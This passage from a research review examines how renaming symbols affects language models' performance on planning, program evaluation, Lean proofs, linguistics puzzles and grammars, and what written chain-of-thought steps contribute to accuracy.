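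The evidence that Gemini did not recognise the domains is good but not conclusive, because it depends on the model's reasoning text. Google's public interface shows only a summary of that text, according to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), so Gemini may have recognised a domain without this appearing in the summary. A model can also recover part of the meaning without identifying the domain. It might notice that one random string behaves like "is at" and another like "move", much as the models in Pashby's test translated "wug" back into "siblings".

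Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to keep the model from recognizing Blocksworld by rewriting it as a problem about a graph, a network of nodes joined by arrows. The table became a root node, each tower became a branch, and the hand became a transfer node that could hold one other node. To unstack a block, the model had to detach a node with nothing below it in its branch.

On the ordinary version, Gemini 3 Pro solved problems that required building a tower from more than 100 blocks buried in other towers. On the graph version, it began to fail occasionally at about 90 blocks and consistently after 150. In a separate series, the towers also grew taller and more numerous as goal blocks were added. There, it solved some graph problems larger than any it solved as Blocksworld, but it also began making errors at smaller sizes on the graph version.

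Gemini 3 Pro could plan without any mention of blocks or towers, but "root", "leaf" and "detach" have familiar meanings in computing and describe the new problem accurately. Because the experiment replaced one meaningful vocabulary with another, it is weaker evidence than success with random strings.

### More reasoning in place of meaning

Gemini 3.1 Pro's small meaning gap came at a cost. Corrêa and colleagues found that it used substantially more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. The earlier o1 models show a similar pattern in the average time they took per Blocksworld problem:

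| Solver | Plain | Deceptive names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 40 seconds | 83 seconds | 111 seconds |
| o1-mini | 11 seconds | 36 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Fast Downward (classical planner) | 0.12 seconds | 0.12 seconds | 0.12 seconds |

The extra computation probably has two causes. Without meaningful names as reminders, the model has to do more work to find out what each action does and to keep track of the state. Random strings also take more tokens to copy, so even a chain of thought with the same steps would be longer. Counting steps instead of tokens, or renaming with short, ordinary words, would help separate the two causes.

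Longer chains can lower accuracy when a model's tokens are limited. Bohnet and colleagues found that on the Blocksworld problems Gemini 3 Pro solved, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest possible plan. At that rate, 65,536 tokens are enough for a plan of about 1,400 steps. If new names doubled the tokens per step, the same budget would cover only about 700 steps. Running out of tokens may explain some of the tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro lost, and its meaning gap would probably be larger under a tighter limit.

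This makes the amount of reasoning important for interpreting more recent PlanBench scores. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, in an updated version of *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The models worked without planning software in these runs:

| Model | Logistics, plain | Logistics, deceptive | Blocksworld, deceptive |
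|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.3% | 7.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 97.5% | 97.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash did equally well with ordinary and deceptive names, while GPT-5.4 lost most of its accuracy in Logistics. It would be surprising if the newer OpenAI model were really this weak, because GPT-5-mini, which is older and smaller, averaged 76.6% over the study's four sets of PlanBench problems, compared with 28% for GPT-5.4. One plausible explanation is that GPT-5.4 ran with little or no reasoning, in which case its result is better evidence of how well it answers directly than of what it can do when it reasons.

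The scores are also less exact than those from a validation program. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether each plan matched a reference solution, although a planning problem can have several valid solutions. When it marked the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the PlanBench scores varied by 6 to 10 points. That variation is far too small to explain the 42-point gap in Logistics, and Gemini 3 Flash's scores allow for at most a small gap.

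A small experiment shows the effect of new names more directly on a model that had no room to reason at length. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave the same 40 Blocksworld problems to Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model from Alibaba. They told it to return only the plan, and replaced a growing share of the action and fact names with meaningless tokens:

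| Names replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 67.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 40.0% |

The model wrote more actions that were badly formed or whose preconditions did not hold, but it never refused to answer. With only 40 problems, the differences between neighbouring scores mean little, but the overall drop of 27.5 points is probably real. The gradual decline suggests that each familiar name helps the model somewhat, and that its performance does not depend simply on whether it recognises Blocksworld.

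### Some names do more damage than others

Results from one set of new names may not apply to another. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) compared random English words with names they had optimised to make models fail. They tested an updated DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both reasoning models from 2025, on 250 problems per condition. In Unlock, a simple task, an agent in a grid has to pick up a key and open a door.

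| Task and model | Original names | Random English words | Optimised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |
| Unlock, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |

The random words are ordinary English, so the drops in the middle column cannot come mainly from names that split into many tokens. In Unlock, DeepSeek-R1 lost 10 points with random words but 69 with the optimised names, although the two versions have the same logic. A model that loses few points with one set of names may therefore lose many more with another. However, the optimised names are deliberately extreme, and this study did not test Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best with random strings in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

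Obadinma and Zhu also tested whether DeepSeek-R1 had failed because it could not work out what the names meant. They asked it to use the problem's rules to replace every name with an everyday equivalent, and then to plan with the new vocabulary. It identified the function of most names, including those in vocabularies it had failed with before, and its plans then succeeded at a high rate. GPT-4 had done badly even when given a translation, but it had to translate, plan and translate back in a single answer. DeepSeek-R1 did well when translation and planning were separate tasks, which suggests that it had struggled to work out the meanings and plan at the same time.

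## Following supplied rules in unfamiliar notation: programs, proofs, grammars and language puzzles

A planning prompt specifies what every action requires and changes, so a solver needs nothing beyond the prompt. Researchers have built similar tests from programs, proofs and grammars. In each one, the prompt defines a formal system completely, and the model has to apply its rules many times, usually to the results of earlier steps. But in language puzzles, the prompt contains only examples, and the solver has to infer the rules from them.

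A large meaning gap on a long task can come from a very small difference in accuracy at each step. Suppose a model applies a rule correctly 99.9% of the time with familiar symbols and 99.7% of the time with unfamiliar ones, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. Over 20 steps, it would get 98% of answers right with familiar symbols and 94% with unfamiliar ones, a gap of 4 points. Over 200 steps, the figures would be 82% and 55%, a gap of 27 points.

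### One program under three sets of rules

Thimmaiah and colleagues asked 11 models to work out the final value of every variable in programs written in a small C-like language. The prompt gave the rules of the language in one of two formal notations. One has 78 rules and splits each operation into its smallest parts, with separate rules for evaluating the left side of a sum, evaluating the right side and adding the two. The other has 36 rules and handles a sum in one step.

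This is a single line of a program in each version, for a variable "ans" that equals 4 beforehand:

| Version | Line | New value of ans |
|---|---|---|
| Usual symbols | ans = (ans + 1) | 5 |
| Swapped symbols | ans = (ans + 1) | 3 |
| Rare script | ans □ (ans △ 1) | 5 |

(The square and triangle stand in for two letters of the Caucasian Albanian script.) In the swapped version, the supplied rules exchange plus with minus, multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", and "and" with "or". Numerals keep their usual meaning throughout. Variable names had little meaning in all versions of the short programs, because the researchers had replaced names such as "maxIter" with random strings.

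Swapping the meanings of operators can change which steps a program runs. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, gives an example. The program starts with i = 1, n = 10 and ans = 0. As long as i * i <= n, it adds 1 to both i and ans. Under the usual rules, ans ends at 3, the square root of 10 rounded down. Under the swapped rules, i * i divides i by itself, which gives 1, and "<=" means "at least". Since 1 is not at least 10, the loop never runs and ans stays at 0.

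### Misleading symbols hurt more than unknown ones

The main test used 162 short programs with a median of 19 lines. Four of the models had no special training in reasoning, so Thimmaiah and colleagues tested them both with direct answers and with a chain of thought. These are the percentages of programs they got right with the 36-rule notation, first directly and then with a chain of thought:

| Model | Usual symbols | Swapped symbols | Rare script |
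|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 27 → 70 | 6 → 2 | 14 → 48 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 29 → 77 | 4 → 8 | 12 → 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29 → 75 | 4 → 3 | 12 → 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26 → 78 | 6 → 2 | 8 → 38 |

A chain of thought raised accuracy by 43 to 52 points with the usual symbols and by 30 to 44 points with the rare script. With swapped symbols, it changed accuracy by at most 4 points, although accuracy could have risen by more than 90 points.

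The results with the rare script give only weak support to the idea that written steps need familiar symbols. All four models gained fewer points from writing out steps with the rare script, but Llama and the larger Qwen gained more when measured by the odds of a right answer. The results with swapped symbols show much more clearly that writing out steps did not help these models override a familiar meaning. One plausible reason is that a model can translate an unknown letter into "+" once and then work as usual, but if "+" means subtraction, it has to override the usual meaning every time it writes the symbol.

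The other seven are reasoning models. Three of them are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, and QwQ is from Alibaba. The first score in each pair is for the 36-rule notation and the second is for the 78-rule notation:

| Model | Usual symbols | Swapped symbols | Rare script |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-Qwen 14B | 81 / 58 | 2 / 2 | 40 / 29 |
| DeepSeek R1-Qwen 32B | 93 / 95 | 21 / 3 | 72 / 77 |
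| DeepSeek R1-Llama 70B | 88 / 89 | 2 / 2 | 58 / 59 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 / 98 | 71 / 7 | 82 / 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 100 | 41 / 63 | 84 / 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 / 100 | 79 / 79 | 94 / 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 99 | 97 / 98 | 94 / 100 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 94% in every version. The other ten models' scores all fell more with swapped symbols than with the rare script. Reasoning training was evidently not enough to prevent this, since R1-Llama 70B fell from 88% to 2%.

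The notation of the rules also had a large effect on accuracy. QwQ got 71% of the swapped programs right with one notation and 7% with the other, although both sets of rules describe the same language. Researchers who tested only one notation could have concluded that QwQ usually overrides familiar meanings or that it almost never does, depending on which notation they used.

High scores with the usual symbols don't show that a model used the supplied rules. With no rules in the prompt, Llama with a chain of thought still scored 75%, the same as with the 36 rules, and GPT-5-mini scored 100%. Both models could use what they had learned about C, much as GPT-4 could use what it had learned about families. The swapped version is a better test of whether a model follows the rules, because that prior knowledge leads to wrong answers.

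Swapped symbols also caused errors in a task with almost nothing to keep track of, where the model only had to list, in order, the rules that apply to a single statement. With the 36-rule notation, o3-mini was right 93% of the time with the usual symbols, 84% with the rare script and 65% with swapped symbols. Long chains of steps are therefore not the only source of these errors, though they may make the problem worse.

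### Token splitting and longer programs

To check whether token splitting had caused the drop with the rare script, Thimmaiah and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini new symbols that were each a single token. With a chain of thought and the 78-rule notation, it scored 21.8% with the rare script and 19.3% with the single-token symbols. If splitting had been the main cause, the single-token score should have been much higher. The control isn't perfect, because something else about the runs must have differed. In the main results, the same model scored 27% with the rare script, and 38% with the other notation, where the control gives 18.1%. But the single-token scores are far below the 65% and 78% that the model reached with the usual symbols.

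Marinov and colleagues also used single-token symbols. Their models only had to decide whether a program would run or stop with an error, and to name the broken rule if there was one. For example, the square-root program fails if one line sets n to 0 and the next divides by n. With swapped symbols, the slash means multiplication, so the second line causes no error. The open-source models in this study still did especially badly with swapped and new symbols, so neither split tokens nor the need to write a long answer can fully explain such failures.

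Program length had a larger effect. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested their best models on programs that a language model had translated from C++ and on much longer ones from an automatic generator. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with the 36-rule notation:

| Programs | Median length | Usual symbols | Swapped symbols | Rare script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 19 lines | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Translated | 106 lines | 94% | 85% | 91% |
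| Generated | 794 lines | 69% | 26% | 49% |

A model that nearly satisfied renaming invariance on short programs was far from satisfying it on long ones. The number of steps alone doesn't explain the difference, because the translated programs ran for a median of 180 steps and the generated ones for 190, so errors should have compounded similarly. The generated programs have far more text to search, deeper nesting and more places where one variable depends on another. They also doubled in length in the rare script, and the single-token control covered only short programs, so token splitting may have contributed to the 20-point gap.

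On the hardest task, the model had to write out every rule it applied and the value of every variable after each step. Even on short programs, only four models produced any fully correct records. With the 36-rule notation, swapped symbols lowered o3-mini's score from 19% to 3% and GPT-5-mini's from 20% to 14%. Gemini did best, and swapped symbols did not lower its score. It scored 25% in all three versions using the 36-rule notation and between 32% and 35% in those using the other notation. Keeping such a long record free of mistakes was difficult even with the usual symbols, where no model scored above 32%.

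### Proofs with renamed definitions

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial, players start from a few axioms about the counting numbers and prove the familiar laws of arithmetic. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) replaced the names of the game's definitions, operators, axioms and theorems with random characters, but kept the names of commands for building a proof, such as "induction".

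A simple theorem shows why the names don't matter to a valid proof. Suppose "kv" is the new name for zero, "tq" for the next number and "#" for plus. The axioms for addition become:

1. a # kv = a
2. a # tq(d) = tq(a # d)

The theorem is that kv # n = n for every n. Axiom 1 gives kv # kv = kv, so the theorem holds when n is kv. Now suppose kv # d = d for some d. Axiom 2 gives kv # tq(d) = tq(kv # d), which equals tq(d). So the theorem also holds for the next number, tq(d), and by induction for every n. Anyone who can apply the axioms can write this proof without knowing that the theorem means 0 + n = n.

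Li tested five models on 68 theorems at six levels of noise, from the original names to completely random ones. Each model attempted each theorem five times at each level, writing a plan in ordinary language and then Lean code, which Lean checked. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became significantly less accurate when the names changed. The three models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, showed no significant change in accuracy. All five took significantly longer to reply, which matches the extra reasoning that models needed on renamed planning tasks.

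GPT-5's p-value was 0.086, not far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so a larger experiment might have found a small drop. Every model wrote a plan before its proof, so the study compares types of model but does not measure the effect of the written steps.

A model might also have recognised the famous axioms for the counting numbers despite the new names. Li found no reply that translated the names back or mentioned those axioms, but OpenAI does not show users GPT-5's full reasoning. Even a model that recognised the axioms still had to use the new names correctly in a proof that Lean would accept.

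Partly scrambled names sometimes lowered accuracy more than completely random ones. Li suggests that the surviving fragments distracted the models. If so, a partly scrambled familiar name can act like a misleading word, and removing the rest of its meaning can improve accuracy.

### Language puzzles in a new spelling

Contestants in the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students, work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 82 of these puzzles. They changed the spelling of each language so that a model could no longer rely on knowing it.

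The new spelling has to preserve the pattern the puzzle depends on. In Turkish, the suffix for "without" is "-siz" after e or i, "-suz" after o or u, "-süz" after ö or ü, and "-sız" after a or ı. For example, "ev" (house) gives "evsiz" (homeless), and "tuz" (salt) gives "tuzsuz" (without salt). Swapping e with o and i with u turns these words into "ovsuz" and "tizsiz", which follow the same rule. Shuffling the vowels at random would separate the vowels that share a suffix and could make the puzzle impossible. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample of the new puzzles and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved them.

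The best models answered about 59% of the questions correctly with the original spelling and at most 48% with the new spellings. Knowledge of the languages seems to account for much of the drop. When the researchers removed the examples that a solver needs, GPT-4o could still translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. Average accuracy fell by 59 points on both a Japanese puzzle and a Finnish one, and both languages are common in training data. Accuracy fell by a similar amount on five puzzles that the olympiad had not yet published, so memorised solutions cannot explain the whole drop.

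Some of the difficulty comes from the strange spelling itself. In a randomised experiment with 172 people and six fairly easy puzzles, accuracy was 5.7 points lower with the new spelling, presumably because the words looked odd and were harder to handle. Reasoning models lost 5.8 points on the same puzzles, and the cause could be the same. Forcing one multilingual model, Aya-23-35B, to process the words letter by letter did not improve its accuracy. This is weak evidence about stronger models, because Aya-23-35B answered fewer than 9% of even the original questions correctly.

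More written reasoning helped even when the new spelling made knowledge of the language unhelpful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% with its reasoning mode on and 30% with it off, and o3-mini scored 31% with a high reasoning setting and 13% with a low one. The puzzles don't remove all learned meaning, however, because the translations remain in English and general knowledge about how languages work still applies.

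Unlike the program and proof tests, these puzzles also test whether a model can find the rules. With expert guidance added to two respelled puzzles, the average score of four models rose from 66% to 76%. Some errors must have come from failing to discover a rule, so the 48% is a poor measure of how well models apply rules they have.

### Missing meaning or too many rules

Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC*, used nothing but arbitrary labels and varied the size of the problem. The prompt gives a grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols, and the model has to say whether the grammar can produce a given string. A very small grammar might contain these rules:

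- S becomes A B.
- A becomes C D, and B becomes E F.
- C becomes t43, D becomes t51, E becomes t66 and F becomes t72.

Starting from S and applying every rule produces "t43 t51 t66 t72". The grammar cannot produce "t51 t43 t66 t72", because C always comes before D. In larger grammars, a symbol can have many replacements, and the solver has to search for a combination that works.

Petty and colleagues tested eight models in April and May 2025. The best, OpenAI's o3, averaged 70.4%, where guessing would score 50%. Several models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all fell to near chance or below as the number of branching rules approached 500. The labels were equally meaningless in the small and large grammars, so the lack of meaning cannot explain the decline. The success on small grammars shows that models can apply rules whose symbols have no useful learned meaning. Petty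 and colleagues did not test a version with meaningful words, so their results don't show whether such words would have delayed the decline.

The models failed partly because they stopped applying the rules. On short strings, the GPT-4.1 models often derived the string rule by rule in their written steps. On longer strings, they increasingly guessed from superficial features such as length. The correct method takes more work as the string grows, but the models' token use peaked early, at about a tenth of their limit, and then fell. Token use followed the same pattern in o3, whose full reasoning is hidden.

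Comparing the effects of meaning and size requires a test that varies both, as *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) does. The prompt gave the grammar of a made-up language for moving a robot around a grid, and the model had to turn English instructions into a program in that language. The language's keywords were either ordinary words such as "loop" or strings such as "v_xkqm". Xiaomi's open model MiMo-V2-Flash produced the exact structure 10.5% of the time with ordinary keywords and 9.0% with the strings. With the strings, its score fell from 39.0% to 0.5% when the maximum nesting, such as loops inside loops, increased from 2 levels to 20.

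Li and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on familiar keywords, but this comparison gives little support for that. If each score comes from 200 programs, as in their main test, the difference between the keywords is three programs. The comparison also used programs with 10 levels of nesting, and those scores were too low for a large gap to appear. Repeating it with 2 levels would be more informative.

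Models could follow patterns in arbitrary symbols well before these tests, without writing out any steps. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023) tested text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. In a simple pattern of the kind the researchers used, "8 6" becomes "6 8", so "7 9" should become "9 7". They then replaced each digit with a random token from the model's vocabulary. If 8 is "falls", 6 is "+#", 7 is "Ul" and 9 is "Chev", then "falls +#" becomes "+# falls", and "Ul Chev" should become "Chev Ul".

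The model completed 75% of the generated patterns with the standard symbols and 58% with random tokens. On a harder set of 800 visual puzzles, written as grids of symbols, it solved 85 with digits and an average of 44 with random tokens. Familiar symbols clearly helped, but with random tokens the model kept about three-quarters of its accuracy on the generated patterns and half on the puzzles. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models of that period could work only through word meanings. But the patterns mostly required copying and rearranging, which is much less demanding than tracking dozens of variables or finding one cousin in a family of 26.

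### Why programs and proofs seem to disagree

Li's results suggest that reasoning models can do without familiar names, whereas Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models rely on what they learned in pre-training. The results differ much less when the test conditions are similar. The proof test removed meaning without systematically replacing it with a misleading one, so the closest comparison is with the test that used a rare script in short programs. There, GPT-5-mini lost 5 points with one notation and 1 with the other, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 6 with one and gained 1 with the other. Losses this small are compatible with Li's results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1.

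Swapping operators caused the largest drops on short programs, but Li's test included no similar change. Researchers could add one by exchanging the names of addition and multiplication throughout the game. Lean would still accept correct proofs, but a model that recalled the usual laws would write invalid ones. QwQ and o3-mini lost a lot of accuracy when operators were swapped, so a model that succeeds with random names might still fail this test.

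The choice of models explains another part of the difference. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost accuracy on the renamed proofs, just as the four models without reasoning training did on programs in the rare script. Only the proof test included DeepSeek-R1. The program test used smaller models trained on its output, and these lost between 18 and 41 points with the rare script, so "reasoning models" differ greatly in how well they handle new symbols.

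Many proofs in the Natural Number Game also need only a few applications of a rule, and any valid proof of the theorem counts. A program has only one correct sequence of steps, and a single error can change every later value. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the rare script almost perfectly on 19-line programs but lost 20 points on programs with hundreds of lines. Renamed proofs that long might expose the same weakness in the models that did well on Li's 68 theorems.

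## What the words and symbols in the written steps contribute

The tests with plans, programs and proofs changed the words in the problem. Other experiments have changed the words and symbols in the chain of thought, whether in a prompt's worked examples, in the steps a model writes or in its training data. These experiments help explain why written steps raise accuracy and which of their benefits depend on learned meaning.

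### Storing results, cueing knowledge and showing a format

*Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) gives the example of a question about how many legs 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds in a pet store have in total. Using a chain of thought, a model wrote that the 5 dogs have 4 legs each, which makes 20, and that the cats have 8 and the birds 20, for a total of 48.

Once the 20 is in the text, the model can use it in the final sum without working it out again. The problem doesn't state that dogs have 4 legs, but a 4 is a likely continuation after the words "dogs" and "legs", so the step cues knowledge from pre-training. The layout follows the worked examples in the prompt, with a sentence and a small calculation for each part and the answer at the end.

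Written steps can store a result even if their words and symbols don't carry their ordinary meanings. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word to a whiteboard each time. That person could write in any private code they could read back. Similarly, a program can compute each Catalan number (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and so on) from those before it: 42 is 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1. The program would work just as well if it wrote 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and subtracted 10 from each number before using it.

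This argument shows that such codes are possible, but it is not evidence that language models use them. A pre-trained model has been trained far more on numerals and words in their usual senses, so a code that is just as good in principle may be much less reliable in practice.

Cueing knowledge requires learned meaning, because a label like r19 that replaces the word "cousin" cannot help a model recall anything about cousins. Showing a format requires little learned meaning, since a model can copy the layout of a solution without understanding every symbol in it. Renaming a problem removes the cues, but the model can still store results in the written steps if it can copy the new labels accurately. The chain-of-thought gain would therefore disappear on renamed problems if written steps helped only by cueing knowledge, but much of it should remain if they helped only by storing results.

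### Worked examples with altered steps

The earliest experiments altered the examples in the prompt. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh mainly used PaLM 62B, a Google model from 2022. In one of their examples, Shawn has five toys and gets two more from each parent, and the ordinary chain ends with 5 + 4 = 9. With Greek letters in place of the numbers, the chain runs roughly like this:

> Shawn had α toys to begin with. His mom and dad gave him β each, which makes λ more. α + λ = π.

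The researchers changed the example questions to match, but left the test questions alone. These are the percentages of test questions the model answered correctly:

| Task | Direct answer | Ordinary examples | Examples with placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 10.1 | 27.4 | 25.7 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 71.1 | 93.7 | 92.1 |
| Working out dates | 31.6 | 45.2 | 37.4 |
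| Sorting numbers | 46.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude that the exact symbols mostly don't matter. That fits the results on the word problems and the sorting task, but replacing actual dates with the word "DATE" removed more than half of the gain on the date task. In the sports task, the placeholder replaced only the activity. When the researchers also changed the player, accuracy fell to 53.0%, far below the score for direct answers.

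The examples contained no usable numbers, but the test questions did, and so did the steps the model wrote in reply. The result therefore concerns the format of the examples, and shows that the model did not need to see a real calculation to do one. It does not show that the model could have reasoned about α toys itself.

In another variation, the model saw examples that contained only an equation, such as 5 + (2 * 2) = 9, and solved 10.0% of the word problems, no better than when it answered directly. With examples that contained only the sentences, it solved 21.5%. After the equation-only examples, the model answered the pet store question with 5 + 2 + 10 = 17, counting animals instead of legs. Asked how much a crocodile grows in 13 years if it grows 8 inches in 4, it multiplied 8 by 13 to get 104, but the answer is 26. Writing sentences apparently helped the model recall facts and choose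 the right calculation. The comparison may exaggerate this benefit, because the equation-only examples also combined two steps into one formula, which gave the model less chance to store an intermediate result.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, kept ordinary words and numbers but made the reasoning wrong. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35, which leaves 39. The invalid chain notes that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts a 6 that comes from nowhere and arrives at 39. The researchers tested an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, on 800 GSM8K questions:

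| Steps in the examples | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4% |
| Valid | 48.5% |
| Invalid | 39.5% |
| Valid, but in scrambled order | 23.1% |
| About a different problem | 11.0% |

Prompts with invalid steps in their examples kept 73% of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. The paper's figure of 80 to 90% is a share of the whole score, which includes what the model can do without any steps. When the model's final answer was right, its steps were almost always valid, so it had not copied the bad reasoning. Wang and colleagues infer that the model had learned how to solve such problems in pre-training, and that the examples mainly prompted it to write an orderly solution relevant to the question. When the examples were about a different problem, 15 of the 20 chains they read were irrelevant to the question, and many strayed to common subjects such as cats and dogs.

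Those irrelevant examples also ended in wrong answers, which may explain part of the drop in score. When Wang and colleagues took only the sentences from another problem and kept the correct numbers and answer, the model scored 32.8%.

Mistakes in examples did more harm where the steps mainly supplied facts. Wrong sums such as 5 + 3 = 7 lowered PaLM's score on word problems by only 3 points. In the sports task, a typical chain contains the sport a player plays and the sport an activity belongs to. Examples with the wrong sport lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing.

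A model can solve a problem despite a flawed example only if it has already learned a method for the task. Google had trained Flan-PaLM on both of Wang and colleagues' tasks using worked reasoning chains, and none of the alterations to the examples affected it much. The renamed family rules that Tang and colleagues used are much less likely to match a method from training, so the mistakes in their examples may have lowered scores by more than the 9 points lost to invalid steps on familiar word problems.

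Stechly and colleagues asked whether examples can teach a method that the model doesn't already have. Their planning test used 261 Blocksworld problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The most general examples explained a plan in a style that would suit any planning problem. More specific examples gave a method that works for all of Blocksworld, which is to put every block on the table and then rebuild. The most specific gave a method that works only for building single stacks.

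| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Explained plan | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Method for all of Blocksworld | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Method for single stacks | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

In Stechly and colleagues' results, the method for all of Blocksworld helped GPT-4 almost as much as the method for single stacks did, and it helped Claude more. These results don't support their claim that only the narrowest examples came anywhere near the full improvement.

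Their other main finding is sounder. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and accuracy dropped sharply as the required stack grew towards 20, whichever prompt the models received. A taller stack only requires repeating the same action more times, so a model that had learned the method should have done much better. The examples helped mainly on problems very similar to the ones they showed. This limit applied to models from 2024, but Gemini 3 Pro has built towers of more than 100 blocks. The blocks kept their plain names, so the experiment doesn't show whether familiar words made the examples easier to follow.

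In a related test, GPT-4-Turbo had to simplify long expressions of one-digit numbers. It made no mistakes on the 118 possible single calculations but still failed on long expressions. Stechly and colleagues conclude that accumulated errors did not cause the failures and that the model had not learned the procedure. But simplifying a long expression also requires finding the innermost bracket and copying everything else correctly, which the single calculations didn't test. Copying errors could therefore still have caused the failures.

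### Where written steps help most

In Tang and colleagues' tests, written steps did not help ChatGPT answer common-sense questions, which suggests that the main benefit of the steps is not linking familiar meanings. Sprague and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested 14 models on 20 sets of problems. A chain of thought raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but made little difference on common-sense questions. On MMLU, an exam that covers many subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from items where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign.

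To find out why, the researchers separated planning from execution. In one problem, Courtney reported 48 people, which overstated the number by 20%. Planning turns this into the equation 1.2x = 48, and execution solves it to get 40. The models first wrote a plan as a short program or a set of logical formulas. They then either answered at once, worked through the plan in written steps, or passed it to conventional software. On many of the problem sets, having a plan did not account for most of the improvement. Working through the plan in steps helped much more, especially in mathematics, and using the software usually helped even more.

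The chain-of-thought gain therefore seems to come largely from storing intermediate results. A common-sense question often depends on one or two facts that its wording already cues, so there is little to store. An arithmetic problem can require several results, each needed for the next. This explains why the gain is largest on formal problems even though models also do better with familiar words. A model needs the meaning of "overstated" to set up the equation, and the written steps then help it carry out the calculation.

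Execution in these tests involves learned meaning. The model has learned how "48", "×" and "=" behave from many examples.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, compared more and less familiar notation for the same task. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to decode shift ciphers, which move every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "CAT" becomes "FDW". The answers were seven-letter strings, ranging from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

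When GPT-4 had to decode shift ciphers without writing out steps, it got nothing right for most of the 25 possible shifts. When the prompt included an example decoded letter by letter, its accuracy averaged 32%. It was almost perfect when the task used numbers instead of letters. Replacing letters with numbers is a consistent renaming, so GPT-4's accuracy on this task depended heavily on which symbols were used. GPT-4 had presumably had much more practice at adding to numbers than at counting along the alphabet.

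Three factors had statistically separable effects on its accuracy with letters. One was the number of places to count, which for a shift of n is the smaller of n and 26 − n, because moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward 1. Each place adds a chance of error, so accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25. Another factor was memorisation. A shift of 13 requires the most counting, yet accuracy jumped there, probably because internet forums often use that cipher to conceal spoilers.

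The last influence was how probable the answer was as text. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 got 70% of common words right but only 26% of nonsense strings. With a shift of 4 and nonsense answers, the model wrote every letter correctly in its steps for 21 of 100 strings, but gave a different final answer for 14 of those. For example, the steps might spell S, T, A, Z and the final answer might be "STAY". The same tendency toward probable text helped with common words, where the final answer was right in 34 of 100 cases even though the steps contained a mistake.

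A model can thus replace a stored result with a more familiar string. Labels such as "yufevh" are also improbable strings, so a model might make similar errors when copying them through a long chain of thought, although Prabhakar and colleagues did not test this.

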